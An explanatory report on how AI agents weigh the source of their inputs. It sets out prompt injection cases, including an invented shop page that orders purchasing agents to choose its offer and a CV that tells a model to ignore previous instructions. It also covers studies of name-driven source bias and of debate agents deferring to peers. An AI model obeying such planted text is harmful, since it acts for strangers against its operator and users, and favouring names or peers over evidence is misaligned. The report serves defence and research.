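# Hiding or Showing the Source of Inputs to AI Agents: Fair Judgement and Security

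## What does it mean to show or hide the source of a text from an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, acts by calling a tool such as a web browser or an ordering system, takes in the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this loop as the practical difference between an agent and a chatbot. On each pass, the model takes in text from the company that built the application, the person using it, the owners of web pages, and sometimes other agents. Showing the source of a text means leaving the markers that reveal where it came from in the model's input. Hiding the source means removing or masking those markers, which researchers call *anonymization*.

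Research on fair judgement tends to favour hiding the source of a text, because a model may prefer a text with a famous name attached over a better one. Security research tends to favour showing the source, because a model that cannot distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's may follow the stranger's. In both fields, "the source" refers to several facts about a text, and a system can show some of them while hiding others.

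### How an agent's context comes together

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to buy office supplies. The operator, here the department that set up the agent, has given it two standing rules: an order may cost at most €3,500, and payment follows delivery. A manager asks for sixty desk lamps by the end of the month. The agent searches the web and finds three offers for lamps of the same quality: €58 each from a well-known marketplace, €49 from a small shop called Tarnlight, and €55 from another small shop, Osko. All three offers meet the deadline and the budget, so Tarnlight's is the best. Under the product description, Osko's page includes an instruction that purchasing agents must choose its offer and disregard the others. A second agent, which the company runs to check suppliers, has compared the offers and recommends Tarnlight.

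These texts reach the model through the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that holds the agent's instructions, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions the model calls for. The *context* is all the text the model receives for one step. To build it, the harness puts each text into a message and gives the message a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the builder of the application, user for the end user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for whatever a program returns. In the lamp case, the operator's rules go into a developer message, the manager's request into a user message, and the three web pages into tool messages. The text in a tool message is *tool output*. Each time the model calls a tool, the harness adds the result to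 the list of messages and runs the model again on the whole list.

Before the model receives the messages, a template converts the list into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The template also inserts special tokens, the *role tags*, to show where a speaker begins or ends. Each model learns its own convention for these tags in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral's tags mark the start and end of the user's instructions while Zephyr's name the speaker, and either model does far worse with the wrong set. If the harness leaves out the tag that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

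*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model processes, including instructions, web pages and its own reasoning, as a single continuous stream of tokens, with no separate channel for each source. A role tag marks a stretch of that stream to indicate who is speaking, how to interpret the words, and what kind of text should follow.

The harness assigns each role tag, and the tag may not match the text's author. OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that no model wrote, and describes the user role as also a catch-all for data. If the manager pastes a supplier's email into the request, the supplier's words arrive under the user tag. The second agent's assessment is harder to tag because none of the five roles is meant for a colleague. The harness has to label it either as a user message, which has the authority to give instructions,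 or as tool output, which by default does not.

### Obeying and believing

In a *prompt injection* attack, text from a low-authority source gets a model to treat it as an order. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The attack succeeds if the model follows that sentence as an instruction instead of treating it as data to be scored.

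Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with a form of query that keeps the input separate from the commands, so that the database engine can never run the input as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data, and role tags and training can only add one on top. Anthropic (2026), in comments to the US standards institute NIST, wrote that an agent has no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from instructions hidden in it. The consequences are also more serious when a model can act, because a manipulated agent might place an order where a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

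*Deference bias* means giving a claim more or less weight because of who is said to have made it, beyond what that fact justifies as evidence. It can occur without an attacker. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that choose products, hotels and scholarly papers from search results. The study took pairs of items that met the same requirements, kept their titles and descriptions fixed, and swapped the websites shown beside them. Each of the twelve models tested chose the same item more often under the name of a site it favoured than under the name of one it avoided.

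Preferring a well-known site may not always be an error. A well-known marketplace may handle refunds better than an unknown shop, and search results seldom mention refunds, so a careful human buyer might make the same choice. Song and colleagues use the more neutral term "source preference" for what they measured. It becomes deference bias when the name influences the choice more than the site's record justifies, and determining when that happens requires evidence about both the site and the model.

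Prompt injection makes a model obey a source it shouldn't, while deference bias makes it trust a source too much. In the lamp case, Osko's extra line could get the model to obey it even if the model had no opinion about Osko. The marketplace's name could cause deference bias even if every page were honest.

### Four facts about a source

The facts that bear on obeying are mostly different from those that bear on believing. *Source identity* bundles four of them.

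Authority level is how far a source is entitled to give the agent orders. In the OpenAI document, developer messages outrank user messages, while tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked source delegates it. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the August 2026 changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention this ranking. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to respect such a ranking, puts tool messages last and treats them as untrusted.

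Osko's line shows the difference between giving tool output the lowest rank and giving it no authority. If instructions are only ranked, a low-ranking one still counts as long as it is compatible with everything above it, and nothing in the operator's rules or the manager's request explicitly forbids buying from Osko. A rule that tool output has no authority excludes the line whether or not it conflicts with them.

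A text's channel is the route by which it arrived, such as a user message, a web page or a file. Channel often serves as a stand-in for authority, but a text can have more or less authority than its channel suggests. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has already altered. The text still arrives through a tool, but the user has given the page authority. OpenAI advises the assistant to question the suspicious steps and ask the user before carrying them out.

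Most people use "source" to mean a name or reputation, such as the marketplace, Tarnlight or Osko. It may appear in a web address, a logo's caption or the text itself, but the role tag doesn't include it, so all three offers arrive under the same tool tag.

The remaining fact about a text's source is whether the model itself or a peer wrote it. Ye and colleagues describe the assistant tag as marking text as the model's own output, to trust and continue from. An agent's earlier notes therefore carry a marker that the second agent's assessment lacks, regardless of which is better argued.

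| Fact | In the purchasing case | Debiasing methods | Security methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority level | The operator's rules bind; an offer page commands nothing | Usually leave it visible | Need it |
| Channel | Developer message, user message or fetched web page | Usually leave it visible | Need it |
| Name or reputation | The marketplace, Tarnlight, Osko | Usually remove it | Need it for some decisions |
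| Self or peer | The agent's own notes, or the second agent's assessment | Remove it in debates between models | Need it, so that outside text cannot pass for the agent's own |

A debiasing method typically hides which site a text came from but not the channel it came through. In one test, Song and colleagues withheld the web addresses and masked the site names in titles and descriptions, but the agent could still see that the items were search results. To judge how well each item met the request, they used a separate model that received only the title and a snippet of content, with addresses and site names removed. A system that must keep several anonymous texts apart can give each a *pseudonym*, a neutral label such as "Offer 2".

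One string of text can carry several facts about its source, which makes it hard to satisfy both fields in the table by hiding the name and keeping the rank and the channel. A shop's web address, for example, identifies the shop and also shows the agent where a payment or private data would go. A debiasing method may therefore mask an address that a security check has to read. OpenAI asks the assistant to consider, before a tool call, how trustworthy the tool is and also the particular endpoint or counterparty. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text should keep only the privileges that this party would have. To apply that rule, some part of the system has to identify the party.

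The problem gets worse when agents copy text from other sources. Suppose the second agent had read Osko's page and repeated its extra line in the assessment. The purchasing agent would then receive a stranger's command labelled as a colleague's. A tag naming only the last sender would not show where the command came from. That requires *provenance*, a record of a text's origin and everyone who passed it on.

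### The lamp order with everything shown, and with nothing

If the harness passes on every marker it has (roles, addresses, shop names, and the identity of the agent behind the assessment), the model has the information it needs to treat Osko's line as the content of a web page. The model can still ignore these markers, because they are only tokens in its input and don't restrict its access to the ordering system.

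But the agent now also sees the marketplace's name when it compares the offers. The marketplace's lamps cost €540 more than Tarnlight's for the whole order, and a model with a strong enough preference for the site might buy them anyway. Nobody would be alerted, because the order is under €3,500 and payment follows delivery, which satisfies both of the operator's rules, and the manager gets sixty good lamps. If the agent had also written itself an early note in favour of the marketplace, the tag on that note could lead it to give the note more weight than the second agent's advice. The company would overpay a little, perhaps on every order, and the small shops would lose sales that their offers had earned.

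If the harness strips every marker and passes on only the text, the marketplace at €58 and Tarnlight at €49 compete on price and quality, as the debiasing researcher wants. But the context then contains three unmarked demands: keep the order under €3,500, buy sixty lamps by the end of the month, and choose this offer and disregard the others. The last comes from Osko, but it addresses purchasing agents in general and sounds rather like company policy. The model can only guess from the wording which demands it must follow. OpenAI advises asking for confirmation before a costly action when the provenance of an instruction is unclear. Here that applies to every instruction, including the manager's, so an agent following the advice would have to query the whole order. The assessment of the offers suffers too, because a recommendation of Tarnlight could have come from the company's own checker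 or from Tarnlight itself.

A harness could hardly go this far with a chat model, which may need a tag just to begin its reply. But it can do the same damage by pasting the three web pages into the manager's message, under a single user tag and without quotation marks. Osko's line then has the same apparent status as the manager's request.

Many designs fall between these two. The harness can keep a record that the model never receives, or it can give one model the names and another only the offers. It remains an open question which facts about a source each part of an agent system should have, and in what form, for the agent to judge a text by its content and still take orders only from those entitled to give them.

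## How strongly do models favour a text because of the name attached to it?

In the lamp order, the company loses money only if the marketplace's name outweighs a better offer from Tarnlight. Song and colleagues measured how often something like this happens in live web search. In October 2026 they reported on twelve models run as agents on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for scholarly papers. Each agent wrote its own search query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It then selected as many results as it judged suitable, but couldn't open any of the pages first.

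### Measuring a preference in live search

A site's share of the selections is, by itself, weak evidence that a model favours its name. Amazon's listings, for example, may fit more requests, or the search engine may show them in better positions. A fair comparison needs equally suitable items shown in the same position on the list.

To find equally suitable items, the researchers split each request into checkable requirements, such as a colour, a price limit or a district. A separate model judged each result without seeing its source, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Two results from different sites formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements.

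To control for position, the researchers showed the agent each list several times, rotating the items by one place each time, until each item had appeared once in every place. For each place, they could then compare whether the agent selected item A when A was there with whether it selected item B when B was there. A comparison scores +1 if the agent selected only A, −1 if only B, and 0 if both or neither.

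Simply averaging these scores would flatter a site whose rivals happened to be unpopular. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that works out ratings from the results of many paired contests. It gives each site a rating, β, with the average site at zero. The site's *preference score* is then

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The three terms in the denominator are the relative weights of three outcomes: the agent selects only this site's item, selects only the average site's item, or selects both or neither (a tie). A larger ν means more ties. If an agent selects only this site's item in 30% of comparisons, only the other item in 20%, and both or neither in the remaining half, the site's score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Below, a site is "favoured" if its rating is above average by more than chance would explain, and "avoided"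 if its rating is below average by the same test.

### Favoured sites against better items

All twelve models favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three domains. Among the four most common sites in each domain, the median score was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely favoured and avoided the same sites. The preprint site arXiv scored between +16 and +34 with every model in searches for papers, while Facebook scored between −19 and −52 in hotel searches.

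Some of these preferences look sensible, since few people would book a hotel from a Facebook post. Others are harder to explain. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia, even though the hotels being compared met the same requirements.

To see whether this harms the user, Song and colleagues paired results where one met one more requirement than the other. They counted an *inversion* when the agent selected only the worse result, and ignored cases where it selected both or neither. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the median inversion rate across models and domains was 68%. With the sites reversed, it was 2%. Between two neutral sites it was 19%, which gives some idea of how often agents choose badly without a strong preference.

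The models varied a lot. In shopping, the 68% figure was 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 92% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Most models were also influenced more by which sites to avoid than by which to favour. They passed over a better item more often when it came from an avoided site and its rival came from a neutral one than when it came from a neutral site and its rival came from a favoured one.

The 68% covers only the pairings where a preference works against the better item, so it isn't an error rate for agents in general. The site ratings and the inversions also come from the same runs. If Walmart's extracts were more informative than a rival's in a way the requirements missed, both Walmart's rating and its inversions would rise, and the name would seem to have more influence than it does.

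### Changing only the name

Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the name by replaying the same result lists to eleven of the models, leaving out Gemini because of its cost. They first hid the web addresses and site names, then put the addresses back, and finally showed the original results. Restoring both raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, restoring the address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

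Hiding the source therefore weakened the preference but didn't remove it. The most common favoured sites had a median score of +15 in the original search, so six points is probably less than half of the effect, though this comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of sites. The remaining preference could reflect real differences between listings that the requirements didn't capture, or clues to the source that survived the masking. For example, the masking software looked for a site's name only in that site's own listings, so it would miss a mention of the site in a rival's listing.

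Their name swap gives cleaner evidence. Each matched pair had one item from a favoured site and one from an avoided site. The agent saw each item under both addresses, in both orders, and had to choose one item each time. A model that ignored the address would choose the item shown under the favoured address half of the time. In shopping, Llama-4-Maverick chose it 82% of the time, so the same product was chosen about 65 percentage points more often under the favoured address than under the avoided one. The smallest effect in shopping was 19 points, for GPT-5.4-nano. Effects ranged from 9 to 21 points for papers and from 3 to 24 points for hotels, where three models showed no statistically reliable effect.

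The shopping effects are much larger than the six-point effect of hiding names, perhaps partly because the shopping agent had to choose between two items that met the same requirements. A slight preference can decide that choice, whereas an agent in live search can select both items. The purchasing agent in the lamp case needs one supplier, so its task is closer to the forced choice.

Brands on the products themselves have a similar effect. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave models sets of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, review count and description. In each set, one product carried a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine carried invented ones. A model that treated them equally would recommend the real brand about 10% of the time, but the paper describes its position as "a complete monopoly". Because the products differed only in name, this shows how a name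 breaks a tie, but not how much quality it can outweigh.

*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that the same product page ranks lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting the page to appeal to AI search did not close the gap. A new shop like Tarnlight could be at a disadvantage just because models don't know it, and better copywriting might not help.

### News outlets and invented authorities

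*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to choose between equivalent pieces of content with different names attached. The researchers generated pairs of news stories on the same topic, labelled them with different outlets, and asked which story better met journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

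The preferences depended on topic as well as fame. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This looks more like a judgement about expertise than a blanket preference for big names, and such a judgement will sometimes be sound.

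The study then used real news about 3,855 events from AllSides, which collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. A model saw three articles and picked one to publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Showing the names changed which articles the models picked, and swapping the names shifted the picks with them. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and also picked a right-leaning article when it carried one of those outlets' names.

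The effect of source names complicates research on political bias in models. If a model rarely picks articles from right-leaning outlets, it may be reacting to the outlets' names as well as to the opinions in the articles. Khan and colleagues think this reaction to names helps explain the left-leaning skew that earlier studies found in models' news recommendations.

A source's name can influence a model even if the model has never seen it before. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave thirteen open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed the facts to fictional sources. The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, and favoured private individuals and social media users least. Because the sources were fictional, the models could not have known their track records, so the preference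 must come from the type of source.

Repetition could override this preference. When the researchers showed the social media user's version twice, under the same username, every model favoured it over the government's version, although no new source supported it. An agent that reads several web pages copied from one another could make the same mistake.

### The same opinion from different people

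In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements of opinion on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name.

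With no author given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. When a statement was attributed to an unspecified language model, agreement fell by less than one point in three models and rose by 0.6 points in o3-mini. Attributing it to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by less than 3 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

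The models' explanations suggest why. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person". The rating fell to 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the government's position. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA".

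Germani and Spitale argue that the models judge a statement against the views they expect its author to hold. If so, the ratings partly measure how well the statement fits those expectations, which is not what the researchers asked the models to rate. An author's nationality has no bearing on whether the argument is good, so this is a fairly clear case of deference bias. The drops to 0% are individual examples, though, and the average effects are much smaller.

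In a University of Zurich news release, Spitale advised using language models to assist reasoning and never as judges. That advice is hard to follow with a purchasing agent, because its job is to judge offers.

### Older and newer models

Many of these models are now old. Khan and colleagues tested twelve models with knowledge cutoffs from December 2023 to January 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, from April 2025, and small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B. The four models in Germani and Spitale's study are also at least a year and a half old, and Schuster and colleagues used open models of a similar age. Song and colleagues tested the most current set, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, along with older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. None of these four studies tested an Anthropic model.

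The problem shows little sign of fading as models improve. In the live-search results, Qwen2.5 32B had an average preference of about 12 points, in one direction or the other, across the twelve most common sites, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5 27B averaged about 19 points. The Llama 4 models also had stronger preferences than Llama 3.1 8B, but they are much larger, so size could account for the difference. The older studies may therefore understate the effect in current models, but confirming this would require testing the strongest ones.

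### How training can create a preference

In the live-search study, models tended to favour the sites whose items met more of the users' requirements. Among the 20 most common sites for each model, the correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. If the training data contained a similar pattern, models could have learned to judge an item by its site's name instead of checking the item itself.

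Song and colleagues tested whether training can have this effect. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the one marked as better more likely. They trained three models with eight or nine billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of products. In every pair, one product met exactly one more requirement than the other, and choosing that product was always marked as the better answer. The researchers replaced the real site names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis.

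The only thing they varied was how often the better product carried the name Kelto: in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. After training, the models chose between products that met the same requirements, so the name should have made no difference. Averaged over three pairs of invented names, the results were:

- With the name on the better product in 50% of training pairs, the models chose it 49% to 51% of the time, about the same as before training.
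- With the name on the better product in 80% of pairs, they chose it 70% to 75% of the time.
- With the name on the better product in 20% of pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

The training rewarded only the choice of the better product, yet it also taught the models to favour or avoid a name.

The same method can weaken or reverse an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training on balanced data, in which Amazon had the better product in half of the pairs, this fell to between 50% and 52%. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the pairs, it fell to between 18% and 25%.

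Balanced data almost completely removed the preference, at least for one marketplace and three of its rivals. To use this method, a developer needs to know which names to balance and must decide whether a site's good reputation is deserved before training away the preference for it.

The experiment shows that training can create a preference for a source, but not that commercial models acquired theirs this way. Khan and colleagues have some evidence that the later stages of training matter. Two models built on the same version of Llama, but trained differently afterwards, had markedly different preferences.

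They also checked whether models favour the outlets that appear most often alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". In ten large collections of training text, the counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. What the texts say about an outlet may matter more than how often they mention it, but the study didn't test this.

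### Telling a model to ignore the name

Khan and colleagues tried the simplest remedy with the AllSides articles by telling the model to set aside its preconceptions about news sources and focus only on the quality of the article. The instruction did little to reduce the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and in some cases the preference grew.

Song and colleagues looked at a more specific case, in which the user sets a price limit but the listings don't give a price. One request was for a *Star Wars* children's T-shirt under $50. The agent had seen no price for either listing, but it chose Walmart's over eBay's partly because of "typical Walmart pricing", using the retailer's name in place of the missing information.

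The researchers then tried three changes with five models. They added the same suitable price to both listings, told the model that a site's address is unrelated to the price, or told it that the avoided site usually sells cheaply. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured site's product before any change and after each one.

| Model | At the start | Same price added to both | Told the address has no relation to price | Told the avoided site is usually cheap |
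|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price weakened every model's preference, though only slightly for some. Qwen3.5 27B still chose the favoured site's product about 94% of the time, so a missing price explains only part of its preference. Telling the models that the address is unrelated to the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the avoided site is cheap worked better, but the statement may be false, and it replaces one assumption about a site with another. The operator also has to know in advance which site the model avoids.

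Asking a model which sources it trusts isn't a reliable way to measure how strongly it favours them. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

Models respond better to an instruction that tells them what to look for. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 48% of the time. This rose to 70% when they told it to choose by price. When they told it to choose by delivery speed, it picked the fastest seller 69% of the time, up from 54%. In the lamp case, telling the model to choose the cheapest suitable offer would therefore probably help more than telling it to ignore the shop's name. This works if the operator can say exactly what makes an option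 good, which is harder for a news article or a research paper.

Schuster and colleagues tried instructing models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original ranking of the sources. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked better. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, this combination cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the original preference between sources.

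### Names that models misread

A model can also fail to recognise a source that it would otherwise favour. Khan and colleagues showed models the same news outlets under their ordinary names, web addresses and social media handles. The rankings were mostly similar when the forms of a name looked alike, but there were exceptions. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck, and 51% when given the address of the same account on X.

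So a genuine source can lose the benefit of its reputation because of how its name is written. If models connect names by their appearance, an impostor could also benefit from a trusted outlet's reputation by choosing a similar name, which is more worrying. Khan and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test it with fake accounts. In the lamp case, a dishonest shop could register a web address that looks almost the same as the marketplace's, and in the live-search experiments the address accounted for most of the effect of showing the source.

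## What changes when debating agents cannot tell whose answer is whose?

A label showing which of two answers is a model's own can also influence the model. In the lamp order, the label could affect whether the purchasing agent sticks to its own early note or follows the second agent's advice.

Researchers study this choice in *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer the same question and then revise their answers after reading each other's. The hope is that they will correct each other's mistakes. The agents may be copies of one model or run on different ones. A typical debate has four steps:

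1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The harness shows each agent its own answer and the answers of one or more peers.
3. Each agent writes a new answer. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat for several rounds.
4. The harness counts the final answers and takes the most common one.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, changed only the second step. The standard prompt gives the agent its own answer first, as its "most recent opinion", followed by the "other agents' opinions". The anonymized prompt lists the two answers in random order as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", so the agent cannot tell which is its own. The paper appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

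One of their examples is a question about a baby with persistent diarrhoea after an infection. An agent running Llama 3.1 8B correctly blamed a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also suspected the milk but gave fructose intolerance as its final answer. With the labels, the agent again reasoned to the right answer, then mentioned its peer's opinion and switched to the wrong one. Without the labels, it kept the right answer.

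### Conformity and obstinacy

Choi and colleagues measured how often agents give way by looking only at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed in the previous round. *Conformity* is the share of these cases in which the agent adopts the peer's previous answer. *Obstinacy* is the share in which it repeats its own. The two need not add up to 1, because an agent can also switch to a third answer. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B did so about 40% of the time.

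High conformity doesn't prove bias. An agent may have been unsure of its answer and have found the peer's almost as likely from the start. To separate such doubts from the effect of the labels, the researchers model an agent's belief as a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these parameters, and then draws its answer from those probabilities.)

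Reading the previous round's answers adds to these numbers. Let *a* be the agent's belief in its own previous answer and *b* its belief in the peer's. The agent adds a weight w_own to the first and w_peer to the second. If S is the new total over all possible answers, then

conformity = (b + w_peer) / S

obstinacy = (a + w_own) / S

Subtracting the second from the first gives

conformity − obstinacy = (b − a) / S + (w_peer − w_own) / S

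The term with *a* and *b* reflects what the agent already believed about the two answers, while the term with the weights reflects only whose answers they were. An agent without identity bias gives both answers the same weight, so the second term is zero.

For example, suppose an agent has a belief of 3 in its own answer, 2 in its peer's, and 0 in any other. It gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 4, so the beliefs and weights add up to 10. Conformity is (2 + 4) / 10 = 0.6 and obstinacy is (3 + 1) / 10 = 0.4. The agent usually switches to its peer's answer, although it began with more belief in its own.

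Now suppose the harness removes the labels and the agent gives each answer a weight of 2.5. Conformity falls to 0.45 and obstinacy rises to 0.55, so the gap between them moves from +0.2 to −0.1. The *identity bias coefficient* is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, which here is 0.3. The researchers call a positive coefficient sycophancy, because the labels shift the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative one self-bias, because the labels shift it towards its own.

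### Results for five models

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of the same model, with each agent seeing one peer. They used five open-weight models and four sets of questions: graduate-level science (GPQA), professional medicine (part of MMLU), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the gap between conformity and obstinacy after one round, first with labels and then without.

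| Model | Science | Medicine | Sentence completion | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
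| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

In 18 of the 20 cases, the labels shifted agents towards their peers' answers. The two exceptions were Mistral 7B on medicine and on mathematics. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5 32B on medicine. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, compared with 51% and 49% without labels.

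The belief model predicts an even split for identical agents. Both answers come from the same model, so on average an agent believes its own answer no more strongly than its peer's, and the belief term averages to zero.

### Fewer wrong turns, but similar accuracy

Deferring to a peer is harmless when the peer is right, so Choi and colleagues also measured how often agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a peer's wrong answer, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing a peer's right one. For Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions, removing the labels cut the rate of harmful switches by 64.3% and the rate of corrections by only 14.9%. For most other combinations of model and question set, removing the labels also reduced harmful switches by a larger percentage than corrections.

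The accuracy of the debates nevertheless stayed about the same for both Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B on all four question sets. The researchers also proved that their model predicts this for identical agents.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose each agent has a belief of 3 in the right answer and 2 in the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. If an agent gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 4, it has a 40% chance of being right in the next round when it is right and its peer is wrong, and a 70% chance when it is wrong and its peer is right. Identical agents meet these two situations equally often, so the average is 55%. With equal weights, the chance is 55% in both situations, so the average is the same. An agent that defers too much loses some of its right answers but gains just as many from its peers.

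In this theory, removing the labels reduces wrong turns and corrections by the same number of percentage points. The results for Qwen2.5 32B look better, perhaps because the arguments influenced the model more without the labels. The belief model can't represent this, since it counts answers and ignores the reasons given for them. Even so, a better round of debate may not change the final result much, because agents disagree on only some of the questions and the majority can already outvote one agent that has given up a right answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of how agents change their minds, cites earlier evidence that the vote produces most of the gains reported for debate.

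The cancellation also requires equally reliable agents. If the second agent in the lamp case has read Osko's page and repeats its claims, giving that agent's answer extra weight will lead to fewer right choices overall. If the second agent knows more about suppliers, the extra weight will help. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects real expertise.

### How much of the change comes from the labels?

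Removing the labels did not close every gap. On medicine, Llama 3.1 8B went from leaning towards its peer by 0.151 to leaning towards itself by 0.157. The identity bias coefficient measures this whole swing of about 0.31 as the effect of the labels, although the agent ended up about as far from an even split as before. In four of the 20 cases, the gap was larger without labels than with them.

The remaining gaps are odd, because identical agents reading unlabelled answers in random order should have no way to favour their own. The gaps must come from chance or from some clue the researchers didn't remove. The results table has no error margins, so it is hard to tell which.

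The two prompts also differ in the order of the answers. The standard prompt always puts the peer's answer last, just before the instruction to write an updated response, while the anonymized prompt shuffles the order. A model that favours whatever it read last would therefore look as if it deferred to its peer. A model could also favour what it read first. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models graded one another's answers, and answers in a fixed first position scored 0.39 points higher on a ten-point scale than they did in random order. Each position always held the same model's answers, though, so position may not be the only cause. Shuffling the answers in both debate prompts would have removed the problem.

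Another assumption is that the total S is the same with and without labels. In the worked example, the two weights add up to 5 in both conditions. If the agent instead gave each unlabelled answer a weight of 1, the total would be 7, the gap without labels would be about −0.14, and the coefficient would be 0.34 instead of 0.3. When the researchers fitted their model to three real cases, its estimates of the gap with labels were close in two (0.452 against a measured 0.435, and 0.171 against 0.151) but less close in the third (0.483 against 0.392). The coefficient is probably a fair guide to the direction and rough size of the effect, but small differences between models mean little.

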